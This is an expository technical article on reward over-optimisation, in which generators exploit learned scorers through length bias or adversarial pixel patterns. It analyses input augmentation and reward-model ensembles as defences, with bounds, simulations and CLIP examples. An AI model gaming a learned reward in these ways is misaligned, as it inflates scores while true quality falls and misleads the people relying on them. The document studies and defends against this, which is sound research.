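# Input augmentation and model ensembling as defences against over-optimisation of a learned scorer

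## How a generator exploits a learned scorer, and the two defences

Input augmentation and model ensembling make a learned scorer harder to exploit. A scorer is a neural network that predicts how good something is, such as how well a picture fits a caption or how helpful an answer is. Engineers build scorers because the real measurement, often a careful human judgement, is slow and expensive. They then use the scorer's predictions to steer a generator, which can be any model or search procedure that produces candidates and that they select or train for a high score.

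A learned scorer's output, the proxy score, only roughly matches the true quality it is meant to measure. A generator optimised for the proxy score drifts towards candidates that the scorer overrates, so the proxy score keeps rising after true quality has levelled off or begun to fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. Input augmentation either scores altered copies of each candidate or adds altered examples to the scorer's training data. Ensembling combines the outputs of several scorers. How much either defence can help depends on where the scorer's errors come from and how the generator finds them.

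### What a scorer learns from limited data

Text offers the best-documented case. A scorer for text usually goes by the name of reward model, and it is typically a language model trained on human comparisons of answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 64,000 comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts. A labeller read a post x and two summaries and picked the better one. The researchers added to a language model an output that yields one number, r(x, y), for a post and a summary, and trained it to minimise

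loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred summary) − r(x, rejected summary) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores correspond to a predicted preference of 50%, and a lead of 2 points to about 88%.

This loss doesn't distinguish what makes a summary good from what merely correlates with quality. If labellers mostly preferred longer summaries because they covered more of the post, the model can lower its loss by rewarding length. Stiennon and colleagues found this kind of bias when they had labellers make small edits to improve summaries. When the edits also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model in that test preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Doubling the number of training comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons by only about 1.1%.

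A mild bias towards length does little harm while the scorer grades ordinary summaries. It matters once a generator is searching for high scores.

### Two ways of pushing on the score

The simplest search is best-of-n: draw n candidates from the generator and keep the one with the highest score. The generator itself stays as it was, but the distribution of what comes out changes, and the usual measure of the change is the KL divergence. This is the average, over the new outputs y, of log(new probability of y / old probability of y), in units of nats when the logarithm is natural. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a way to picture it. Keeping only candidates from a subset that had probability q at the start costs −log q nats. Best-of-16 does something close to keeping the top sixteenth, which would cost log 16, or 2.77 nats. The exact treatment gives a little less:

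KL(best-of-n) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 the right-hand side is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835, or about 1.84 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which much of the literature states as an equality, is an upper bound, and gave a case where it is a very poor estimate. If a generator has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, best-of-n can at most return the good one every time. The true KL therefore never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the same candidate seldom appears twice. If no single output has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is less than 0.0005 nats for n = 16 and δ of one in a million. Long free-form answers tend to meet this condition, unlike one-word answers.

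Because the cost grows only with the logarithm of n, best-of-n soon runs out of force. OpenAI puts the n needed to reach 10 nats at around 60,000. For stronger optimisation engineers turn to reinforcement learning, which changes the generator's own parameters, step by step, so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Left alone, this can carry the generator a long way from where it began, so the standard recipe subtracts a penalty. In the version of Stiennon and colleagues the quantity to maximise is

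r(x, y) − τ · log( new probability of y / starting probability of y ),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty and the second term averages out to τ times the KL divergence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already used the same device. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for it: it deters the generator from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in training.

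The penalty limits how far the generator moves but doesn't correct the scorer's mistakes. In the exact solution of the penalised problem, which Beirami and colleagues quote, the best generator multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(r/τ) and rescales. Suppose the scorer overrates one answer by 2 points and τ is 0.5. The probability of that answer relative to an equally good, correctly rated one rises by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. Two points of real merit would have the same effect. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a mathematical paper from 2024, shows that if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not nearly as rare as under a bell curve, some generators can reach arbitrarily high scores under a KL penalty with no more true quality than the starting model. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty raises true quality.

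An engineer can also revise the generator's prompt without changing its parameters or the selection step. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system whose scorer was a judge, a language model prompted to grade answers. One revision of the generator's prompt raised the judge's pass rate for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's favoured vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

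### The rise and fall of true quality

Stiennon and colleagues measured over-optimisation using human judgements. They trained a series of generators against an early version of their reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written reference summaries. The summaries improved under light optimisation. With more optimisation, labellers liked them less and less while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

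Human labels are too expensive for tracing such curves in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this problem with a simulation that much of the later work on ensembles copied. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, as the true quality of an answer. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a generator against each smaller model. Since the gold model can score any answer at almost no cost, they could plot true quality at every stage of optimisation.

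The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and measuring scores from the starting generator's average, they fitted

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

with α and β depending on the size of the scorer and its data. The coefficient α is roughly the rate at which early optimisation pays off, and β governs the decline. A little calculus shows what the curves imply. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β with a height of α²/4β, and is back at zero at d = α/β. So at four times the KL divergence of the peak, all the improvement has gone. The reinforcement-learning curve falls away more gently, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Larger scorers had smaller β, hence later and higher peaks. The best-of-n formula also passed a fair test: the researchers chose it on data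 up to n = 1,000 and then checked it at n = 60,000.

One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a 12-million-parameter scorer selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it selected an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions. At n = 30,000, for example, the selected answer to this riddle was about a pothole and had a higher gold score than the sponge.

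Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score the generator reached at a given KL divergence. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping the training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods.

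Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy score would not by itself make the gold score fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus such noise, and quality is also normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) points of real quality. With equal variances that is half a point, so quality rises more slowly than the proxy score but keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to candidates unlike anything in the scorer's training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" no longer holds. Some of the scorer's error is therefore noise and some comes from applying a rule where it doesn't hold, and there is no reason to expect one remedy to fix both equally well.

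The rise and fall isn't inevitable. Wahi points out that a scorer that is wrong by the same constant everywhere still ranks every candidate correctly, so best-of-n can use it without harm. The harm depends on whether the scorer's errors occur among the outputs that optimisation leads to.

Gao and colleagues found that training the scorer on more comparisons helped, but they found no clean law for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a mathematical model. In that model, the largest achievable gain in true quality grows as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the allowed KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. The paper tests the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Peak gold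 scores followed the predicted shape closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest scorer on noise-free labels. A plain log M fitted almost as well there, at 0.990, and the square root was clearly better only for the two larger scorers. Growth is very slow under either formula, and 500 times as many comparisons raise √log M by only about 40% over the tested range. Collecting more data is therefore an inefficient way to counter over-optimisation, which leaves room for methods that make better use of existing comparisons. The experiment again uses a model's scores as the measure of true quality, and the paper leaves a test with human preferences to future work.

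### Altering the input

Score-time augmentation replaces the score of a candidate y by an average over m randomly altered copies:

S(y) = (1/m) · [ s(T₁(y)) + … + s(Tₘ(y)) ],

where s is the scorer and each T is a random alteration, for instance a small shift or crop of an image, or a rewording of a sentence. The hope is that many exploits are brittle. Suppose a particular pattern of pixels draws a score of 3.0 from the scorer, but the same image shifted slightly draws only 0.5. Averaged over the original and seven shifted copies it scores 0.81, and an honest image that scores 1.0 on all eight beats it.

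The formula implies two conditions for augmentation to work. First, the alteration must not change the input's true quality. Mirroring is safe for a photograph of a dog but not for a page of print. Second, the alteration must change the scorer's error. If a scorer overrates long summaries, rewording a long summary without shortening it won't reduce the error.

Training-time augmentation changes the scorer itself. The engineer adds correctly labelled altered or constructed examples to the training data and trains with the same loss as before. To counter the length bias, one could pad a good concise summary with empty phrases and add the pair to the training data, with the concise version marked as preferred. This can remove errors that score-time averaging does not. It also adds no computation when the scorer is in use, whereas score-time augmentation multiplies the scoring computation by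 m. However, somebody has to know the flaw or find it. Adversarial training automates part of the finding by searching for inputs that fool the current scorer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, proposed it as a defence for learned rewards and cautioned that such inputs are only one form of reward hacking.

### Combining several scorers

The same paper suggested using several reward functions at once, since a combination may be harder to hack than any one of them, and listed averaging, the minimum and quantiles as ways of merging them. An ensemble of scorers is this idea applied to neural networks. Each network is a member, and the formula that merges their scores is the aggregation rule. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, set out the three rules that recur most often. For members with scores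 r₁ to r_k on the same candidate:

- mean: (1/k) Σ rᵢ
- minimum: the lowest of the rᵢ
- variance-penalised mean: mean − λ · (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − mean)²

The last rule subtracts λ times the members' disagreement, which lowers the score of any candidate they rate very differently. Coste and colleagues mostly used λ = 0.5.

Suppose an ensemble of three members scores two answers. Answer A is decent, and the members give it 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. Answer B exploits a flaw in the first member alone, and they give it 3.0, 0.2 and 0.1. The last column of the table shows what happens if the other two members share that flaw.

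| Rule | Answer A (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) | Answer B, one member fooled (3.0, 0.2, 0.1) | Answer B, all fooled (3.0, 3.0, 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.10 | 3.00 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.00 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.00 | 0.20 | 3.00 |

When one member is fooled, the mean still picks B, by 1.1 to 1.0, because averaging only reduces the error from about 3 points to about 1. The minimum and the variance-penalised mean both pick A. Any λ above roughly 0.06 is large enough for the penalised mean to do so here, but variance is in squared units of score, so a λ that suits one set of scorers may be far off for another. When all three members are fooled, there is no disagreement to penalise, and every rule picks B.

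The conservative rules also require the members' scores to share a zero point, which the training loss doesn't guarantee. The loss depends only on differences between two answers to the same prompt, so a member can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing the loss. In the example, subtracting 3 from both of the first member's scores leaves its ranking of A and B unchanged, but A's minimum drops to −2.0 while B's is 0.0, so the minimum now picks the exploit. The variance-penalised mean also switches to the exploit. The plain mean's choice doesn't change, because the constant moves both answers equally. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, address this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

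No such adjustment helps in the last column of the table, where all members share an error. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* already noted that some bad behaviours may affect all the reward functions "in a correlated manner". There is some reason to expect this, since ensemble members are usually trained in similar ways. Coste and colleagues, for example, trained theirs on identical data, starting from the same pretrained model, and varied only the random seed. Eisenstein and colleagues illustrate both isolated and shared errors with real answers from a dialogue assistant. One reply was off-topic but got a positive score from a single member, so the rest of the ensemble could dampen the error. Another was long-winded and never answered the question, but every member scored it as good.

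## What theory says averaging removes and what it leaves

An ensemble's gain over a single scorer depends largely on the average correlation between its members' errors.

### How much error survives the average

Write e₁ to e_J for the errors of J members on one candidate, where an error is a member's score minus the true quality. Suppose each error averages zero over the generator's candidates and has variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between two members' errors. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ². The mean divides the sum by J, so its variance is that total divided by J²:

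Var(mean error) = σ² · ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J ).

As the number of members J grows, the first term goes to zero and the second approaches ρσ². With ρ = 0.5, the variance is 0.6σ² with five members and 0.51σ² with fifty, and adding more can't bring it below 0.5σ².

The same formula gives an effective number of members, the number of independent scorers whose average would be equally accurate:

effective number = J / ( 1 + (J − 1)ρ ).

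Survey statisticians have long used this correction, because interviewing five people from one household gives less information than interviewing five strangers. Five members with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and adding more members can never raise that figure above 1/ρ, which here is 2. Three members with ρ = 0.1 are equivalent to 2.5, so making members less alike can help more than adding any number of them.

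The correlation ρ between reward models' errors also depends on the answers being scored. Two models may make unrelated errors on ordinary answers and the same error on very long ones, so a ρ measured before optimisation may underestimate the correlation on the answers that optimisation produces.

### What a search can extract

Variance describes a typical candidate, whereas best-of-n picks an untypical one. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connect the two. They write each member's score as true quality, plus an offset that is the same for all candidates for that prompt, plus an error that varies from candidate to candidate. The ensemble then picks the candidate with the highest mean score out of K. Its overstatement is the amount by which that mean score exceeds the candidate's true quality, and on average

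overstatement ≤ average offset + √(2v log K).

If errors are normally distributed, v is the variance of the mean error. More generally, the bound requires the mean error to be sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. In symbols, the average of exp(t · error) is at most exp(t²v/2) for every t.

The proof is short. The winner's error cannot exceed M, the largest error among the K candidates. For any positive t, exp(tM) is at most the sum of exp(t · error) over all K candidates, because M is one of those errors and every term is positive. The average of that sum is at most K · exp(t²v/2). Since exp(t · average of M) is no larger than the average of exp(tM), taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

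average of M ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2.

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K). The bound holds even if the candidates' errors depend on one another. The offset affects the size of the overstatement but not which candidate is chosen.

The table applies the bound to K = 32 and σ = 1. The last two columns depend on a further assumption, that true quality is also normally distributed with variance 1 and independent of the errors. This lets us calculate the expected outcome as well as a ceiling on it. The largest of 32 standard normal draws averages 2.07, so a perfect scorer would find a candidate of that quality on average.

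| Ensemble | Variance of mean error | Bound on overstatement | Expected overstatement | Expected true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scorer | 1.0 | 2.63 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Five members, ρ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.04 | 0.98 | 1.64 |
| Unlimited members, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.86 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| Five members, ρ = 0 | 0.2 | 1.18 | 0.38 | 1.89 |

If a single scorer has a certain bound at K candidates, setting the two bounds equal shows that an ensemble has the same bound at K raised to the power of its effective number of members. With five members at ρ = 0.5, the ensemble therefore reaches the single scorer's 32-candidate bound at about 320 candidates. By the best-of-n formula, this increases the KL divergence from about 2.5 to 4.8 nats. Unlimited members at the same ρ would reach the same bound at 1,024 candidates, and five independent members would reach it at more than 33 million.

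These comparisons are between loose upper bounds. Across 120 simulated combinations of J, ρ and K with normal errors, Afrin and Shihab found that the winner's overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound. Their bound on the true quality lost by not picking the best of the K candidates is 2√(2v log K), and the simulated loss stayed below 12% of it. In the table, going from one scorer to five with ρ = 0.5 cuts the expected overstatement by a third but raises the winner's quality by only about an eighth. An ensemble improves the accuracy of the reported score more than the quality of the chosen candidate, and Afrin and Shihab's audit of real reward models suggested the same.

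The bound still holds when a search uses earlier scores to choose each new candidate, but only if the errors average zero and stay sub-Gaussian given that history. Reinforcement learning can break this condition by moving the generator towards outputs that the scorer overrates. Afrin and Shihab say explicitly that their result, which is about drawing many candidates from a fixed generator, doesn't cover a generator trained without such a guarantee.

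### Errors that depend on quality

Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured, but errors that depend on quality can.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out a simple case. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have the wider spread, best-of-n at first becomes more accurate and later less so. With few draws the averages decide, while with many draws the spread does, because the highest of n scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. Wrong answers catch up at about

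n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / ( 2(σ_w − σ_c)² ) ).

The paper treats this as a rough crossover, not as the exact best n. With a lead of 2 points and spreads of 1 and 1.5, n* is about 3,000.

An ensemble can delay the crossover, n*. If both spreads consist entirely of member error with the same correlation ρ, averaging divides each spread by the square root of the effective number of members, which raises n* to the power of that number. Five members at ρ = 0.5 would move n* from about 3,000 to about 600,000. If every member instead overrates the same confident-sounding wrong answers, ρ is 1 and n* stays at about 3,000.

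A footnote in *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives a more extreme example. True quality is normally distributed with variance 1. The scorer's error is normally distributed with variance 4 when quality lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise, so the scorer is unbiased at every level of quality. Yet expected quality doesn't keep rising as the acceptance threshold rises, because a very high score is far more likely to come from a large error on a middling candidate than from high quality. The footnote gives the limit of expected quality as 0, but with these numbers it should be 1, because the middling candidates most likely to pass a very high threshold are those with quality near 1.

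Averaging five members with independent errors would cut the error variance from 4 to 0.8, which is less than the variance of quality. Four members would cut it only to 1, which is not quite enough. With five, the highest scores would come from truly excellent candidates, and quality would rise without limit as optimisation continued. The ensemble would then change the end result of optimisation as well as the speed of reaching it, but only because the errors are independent.

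### Disagreement and shared error

The members' disagreement, which is the variance that the penalised mean uses, measures only the error that averaging removes, not the shared error that survives. If the members have the same offset for a prompt, the expected disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. Adding this to the variance of the mean error gives exactly σ², so a member's error variance splits into a part that survives averaging and a part that appears as disagreement.

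Consider two ensembles of five members, all with error variance 1. Each member's error is a shared part plus a separate part.

| | Mostly shared error | Mostly separate error |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the shared part | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Variance of each separate part | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Variance of the mean error | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Bound on overstatement, K = 32 | 2.53 | 1.39 |

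The ensemble whose members nearly always agree is much easier to exploit, so choosing an ensemble for its members' agreement would mean choosing the less reliable one.

Disagreement on a single candidate can be just as uninformative. When the members' separate errors are normal with equal variance, the spread of their scores is statistically independent of the error in their mean, a standard property of normal samples. Subtracting a variance penalty then only adds noise to the ranking. Taking the minimum score also does worse than taking the mean. With five independent errors of variance 1, the minimum has a variance of about 0.45 and the mean has a variance of 0.2. The variance penalty and the minimum can beat the mean only when errors are far from normal, as in the earlier example of one fooled member.

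The members' scores alone cannot reveal how much error the members share, however many members there are. If every member gives long answers two extra points, long answers may really be two points better, or every member may overrate them by two points. The scores, the disagreement and the correlations between scores would be the same in either case. Afrin and Shihab prove the general version in one line, by showing that adding any function h to the true quality of each candidate and subtracting h from every member's error leaves all scores unchanged. Finding out how much error is shared requires either an outside measure of quality or an assumption about the form of the errors.

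Noise in the outside measure looks just like an error the members share. If an engineer estimates each member's error by subtracting a stronger model's score from the member's score, any noise in the stronger model's score enters all the estimates at once. In a simulation with four members and ρ = 0.5, the true variance of the mean error was 0.625. When the outside measure had a noise variance of 1, the estimated variance was 1.626, while the disagreement between members didn't change.

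Two outside measures can fix this if their noise is independent. If we compute the errors separately against each measure and take the covariance of the two sets, the noise cancels on average. In simulation, this gave an estimate of 0.623. Two similar language models would be a poor choice because they may well share errors. Simulations with a gold reward model avoid the noise problem.

### A convergence theorem and its assumption

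A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple, 2026) seems to give a stronger guarantee. It applies to a generator that exactly solves the KL-penalised problem with penalty strength τ. The theorem bounds the gap between the true quality this generator reaches when the scorer is the mean of J reward models and the quality it would reach with a perfect scorer. On average, the gap is at most a constant times 1/√J, so using four times as many reward models would halve the bound.

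The proof has three steps. With the exact solution's weights, proportional to exp(score/τ), the gain in true quality equals the covariance between true quality and weight under the starting generator. Next, a small change in the scorer makes only a small change in the weights, so that

gap ≤ (W/τ) · (standard deviation of true quality) · (root-mean-square error of the scorer),

where W is a ceiling on the weights. Finally, if the members are independent draws from some distribution of scorers whose average is the true quality, their errors are uncorrelated and the mean's root-mean-square error is the single member's divided by √J.

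The constant is large when optimisation is strong. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, the proof allows W to be as large as exp(2/τ), so W/τ can reach about 7 for τ = 1, about 109 for τ = 0.5 and nearly 5 billion for τ = 0.1. The gap cannot exceed 2 on that scale. When the penalty is weak, the theorem therefore gives the right rate in the limit but no useful guarantee for an ensemble of practical size. The paper's experiments compare best-of-n and reinforcement learning with the theoretical trade-off between reward and KL divergence, and do not test the theorem.

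The more serious limit is the assumption in the last step. If members differ only in their random seed, like those of Coste and colleagues, and the data and pretrained model are held fixed, each seed is an independent draw, so independence holds. But the average over seeds is then true quality plus any mistakes that every member learns from the data and the pretrained model. The ensemble therefore converges at the predicted rate to a scorer that still makes those mistakes. If the data are instead treated as random, so that the mistakes average out over hypothetical repetitions of the data collection, the members' errors are correlated and the last step fails.

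The root-mean-square error of an ensemble with J members is √(shared variance + separate variance/J), so adding members cannot reduce it below √(shared variance). Monteiro Paes and colleagues list the requirement that proxies be unbiased on average among their limitations, and they leave systematic bias to future work.

Their appendix also gives an example of how such a bias could arise. Suppose labellers compare refusals only with other refusals, and helpful answers only with other helpful answers. Adding any number M to the score of every refusal and subtracting M from the score of every helpful answer leaves the difference within each pair unchanged, and so the loss too. The data therefore cannot determine how refusals rank against helpful answers. An ensemble helps if its members learn different offsets that scatter around the right value, but if the shared pretrained model pushes them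 all towards refusals, averaging preserves that bias.

### Rare, enormous errors

The √log K bound relies on tails no heavier than normal ones. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the probability of an error above x falls as exp(−x^θ), the expected largest of n errors grows as (log n)^(1/θ). At n = 1,000, this is 2.6 for θ = 2, which behaves like the normal case, 6.9 for θ = 1 and 48 for θ = 0.5, all up to a constant. Distributions with θ below 1 are heavy-tailed, meaning that large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay.

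Power laws have even heavier tails, and they show why a KL penalty fails in the theorem of *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose the probability that a score exceeds x is x⁻³. Raising the probability of a score above 100 to 1% adds about 1.5 points to the average score and about 0.08 nats of KL divergence. Raising the probability of a score above 1,000 to 0.1% adds the same 1.5 points but only 0.013 nats. A generator can therefore get the same gain with almost no KL divergence by aiming at ever rarer outputs, and its true quality hardly changes because it behaves as before on nearly every draw. With an exponential tail, the same two changes add about 1 point each and 0.94 and 0.99 nats, so aiming at rarer outputs does not reduce the divergence.

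The paper has no result on ensembles, but its definitions are enough to compare the mean with the minimum. Let J members have independent errors, each exceeding x with probability x^(−α). When a sum of heavy-tailed errors is very large, the cause is usually one enormous term and not several fairly large ones. For the mean to exceed x, then, some member's error must typically exceed Jx, which has probability

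J · (Jx)^(−α) = J^(1−α) · x^(−α).

Taking the mean of J errors lowers the tail probability by a constant factor but does not change the exponent. The minimum exceeds x only if all J errors do, which has probability x^(−αJ). With α = 3 and J = 5, the mean makes an error above a high threshold 25 times less likely, while the minimum changes the tail from x⁻³ to x⁻¹⁵.

The mean of five scorers has errors as large at 800 candidates as a single scorer has at 32, so 25 times as many candidates cancel the benefit of averaging. If the members' errors were independent and normal, the mean would not match a single scorer's errors at 32 candidates until there were 33 million. Taking the minimum works far better, but its errors still follow a heavy-tailed power law, with exponent 15, so the theorem still applies in the limit. The minimum can also reject a good candidate because one member scores it far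 too low. If enormous negative errors are as common as positive ones, this is about five times as likely as with a single scorer.

All this changes if the members share even a little of the heavy tail. Suppose that on one candidate in a hundred, all five members have the same additional error, drawn from the same power law. The table gives the threshold that the error exceeds on about one candidate in a million.

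| Rule | Separate errors only | With a shared error on 1% of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One scorer | 100 | 100 |
| Mean of five | 34 | 37 |
| Minimum of five | 2.5 | 22 |

The shared error enters every member's score in full, so it enters the minimum too. It removes most of the minimum's advantage, even though the average correlation between members is only about 0.04 and the effective number of members is still 4.3. A low average correlation is reassuring about ordinary errors but is little evidence about extreme ones. Afrin and Shihab warn that a variance estimate can be severely optimistic when errors are heavy-tailed, even if the variance itself is accurate.

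Whether real scorers have heavy-tailed errors is uncertain. In 2024 *Catastrophic Goodhart* examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores on 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normal, but its scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched for token strings with very high scores. The best ones were so improbable that using them 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and gained less than 0.03 points. They concluded that the tails were probably light, and that over-optimisation of the kind Gao and colleagues measured more likely came from errors that depend on quality. However, their search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

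Later papers haven't settled the matter. Zhang and colleagues test heavy tails that they introduce on purpose or produce by attacking the scorer's input. Their remedy acts on the generator, replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises making very rare outputs common more heavily. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) models the upper tail of the proxy score with a parameter that differs from prompt to prompt. If tails vary that much, no single aggregation rule will be best for every prompt.

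### Altered copies as members of an ensemble

The same variance formula applies to score-time augmentation, which averages one scorer's outputs over m altered copies of a candidate. Here m replaces J, and ρ is the correlation between the scorer's errors on two of those copies.

That correlation is probably high, because two altered copies of an input go through the same network. They share every error that comes from its training data or its particular weights, unless the alteration happens to disturb that error. Separately trained members, by contrast, can differ in whatever their random seeds affect. The milder the alteration, the closer ρ is to 1, but an alteration strong enough to lower ρ a lot may also change the input's true quality.

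However, augmentation is not just a weaker ensemble, because errors can differ both in whether other models share them and in whether they survive a change to the input. Suppose a single scorer's error variance of 1 divides as follows.

| | Survives alteration | Brittle |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all models | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Particular to one model | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If J models each score the same m altered copies, the variance of the overall mean is

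0.4 + 0.1/m + 0.3/J + 0.2/(Jm).

Scoring eight copies with one model reduces the variance to 0.74, because ρ between copies is 0.7. Scoring one copy with each of five models reduces it to 0.6, because ρ between models is 0.5. Doing both reduces it to 0.48 but requires forty evaluations per candidate. With a different division of the variance, augmentation would reduce it more than ensembling. For example, if most exploits were pixel patterns that fool every network of a given design but vanish when the image shifts slightly, augmentation would remove errors that no ensemble of such networks could. Neither defence reduces the 0.4 that comes from errors all models share and that persist when the input is altered, such as a general preference for long answers.

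The spread of scores across copies has the same limitation as disagreement between models. It reveals brittle errors but is zero for an error that survives every alteration. The division in the table describes the candidates before optimisation, and training a generator on the averaged score changes it. The generator gains little from brittle exploits and much more from sturdy ones, so sturdy exploits become more common as training proceeds, and the correlation between copies rises.

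## Augmented views and several models when the scorer judges images

Brittle and sturdy exploits are easiest to tell apart when the scorer rates images, because a person can look at a high-scoring image and see at once whether it shows what it should. Most of the evidence concerns CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with their captions. One network turns an image into a vector and the other turns a text into a vector. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

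s(text, image) = ⟨f(text), f(image)⟩ / ( ‖f(text)‖ · ‖f(image)‖ ).

A score of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. Every step from pixels to score is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, then adjust all the pixels to raise it. Repeating this many times is called gradient ascent. The search itself generates the image, so nothing needs training.

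### Why plain ascent produces noise

Gradient ascent on raw pixels with an ordinary CLIP model produces images that score almost perfectly but look like noise. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, measured this on 100 photographs. They computed each photograph's CLIP vector, then started from a grey image and adjusted its pixels until its vector matched. The average similarity between the resulting images and the photographs was 0.99 when measured with CLIP, but 0.07 when measured with DINO, a vision model trained without captions.

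Many imperceptible changes to an image can add up to a large change in its score. A 224-by-224 image has 150,528 colour values. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1 and the score's slope with respect to each is only 0.0001. If every value moves by 4/255, a change too small to notice, in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.0001 × 4/255, or about 0.24, which is a lot on a scale that ends at 1. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel and the score would typically move by 0.0006. An image can therefore score well for the text "a cat" either by showing a cat or by containing a pattern of tiny coordinated changes, and the pattern is usually closer to where the search starts.

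In the same example, suppose score-time augmentation shifts the finished image by a few pixels, so the pattern no longer lines up with the slopes. If we assume, optimistically, that the slopes at the new position are unrelated to the old ones, the pattern does no better than random changes, and its effect drops to about 0.0006.

A search that accounts for the shifts can do better by following the average slope over all the copies. With 32 copies whose slopes are unrelated, the slopes mostly cancel in the average, and the same tiny changes gain about 0.033 instead of 0.24. A change that raises the score of every copy, such as giving the animal pointed ears, keeps its full slope. Averaging therefore makes brittle patterns raise the score more slowly, and a search that draws new alterations at every step gains even less from them, because a pattern tuned to one draw barely raises the score on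 the next.

### The first CLIP-guided generators

Averaging the score over altered copies of an image became standard in 2021, when systems that needed no training of their own still competed with the first large text-to-image models. Newer generators have since overtaken those systems, but the averaging is still used.

Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, describe a system that had been public since April 2021. It combines CLIP with VQGAN, a network that turns a grid of numbers, the latent code z, into a picture. Each round has four steps:

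1. VQGAN turns the current z into an image. At the start, z represents either random pixels or a photograph that the user wants to edit.
2. The program takes many random crops of the image and alters each one further with random flips, tilts, changes of perspective, colour shifts and added noise.
3. CLIP turns each crop into a vector. The program measures the squared spherical distance from each vector to the prompt's vector, which grows with the angle between them, and averages the results.
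4. The program computes the gradient of this average with respect to z and adjusts z to reduce it.

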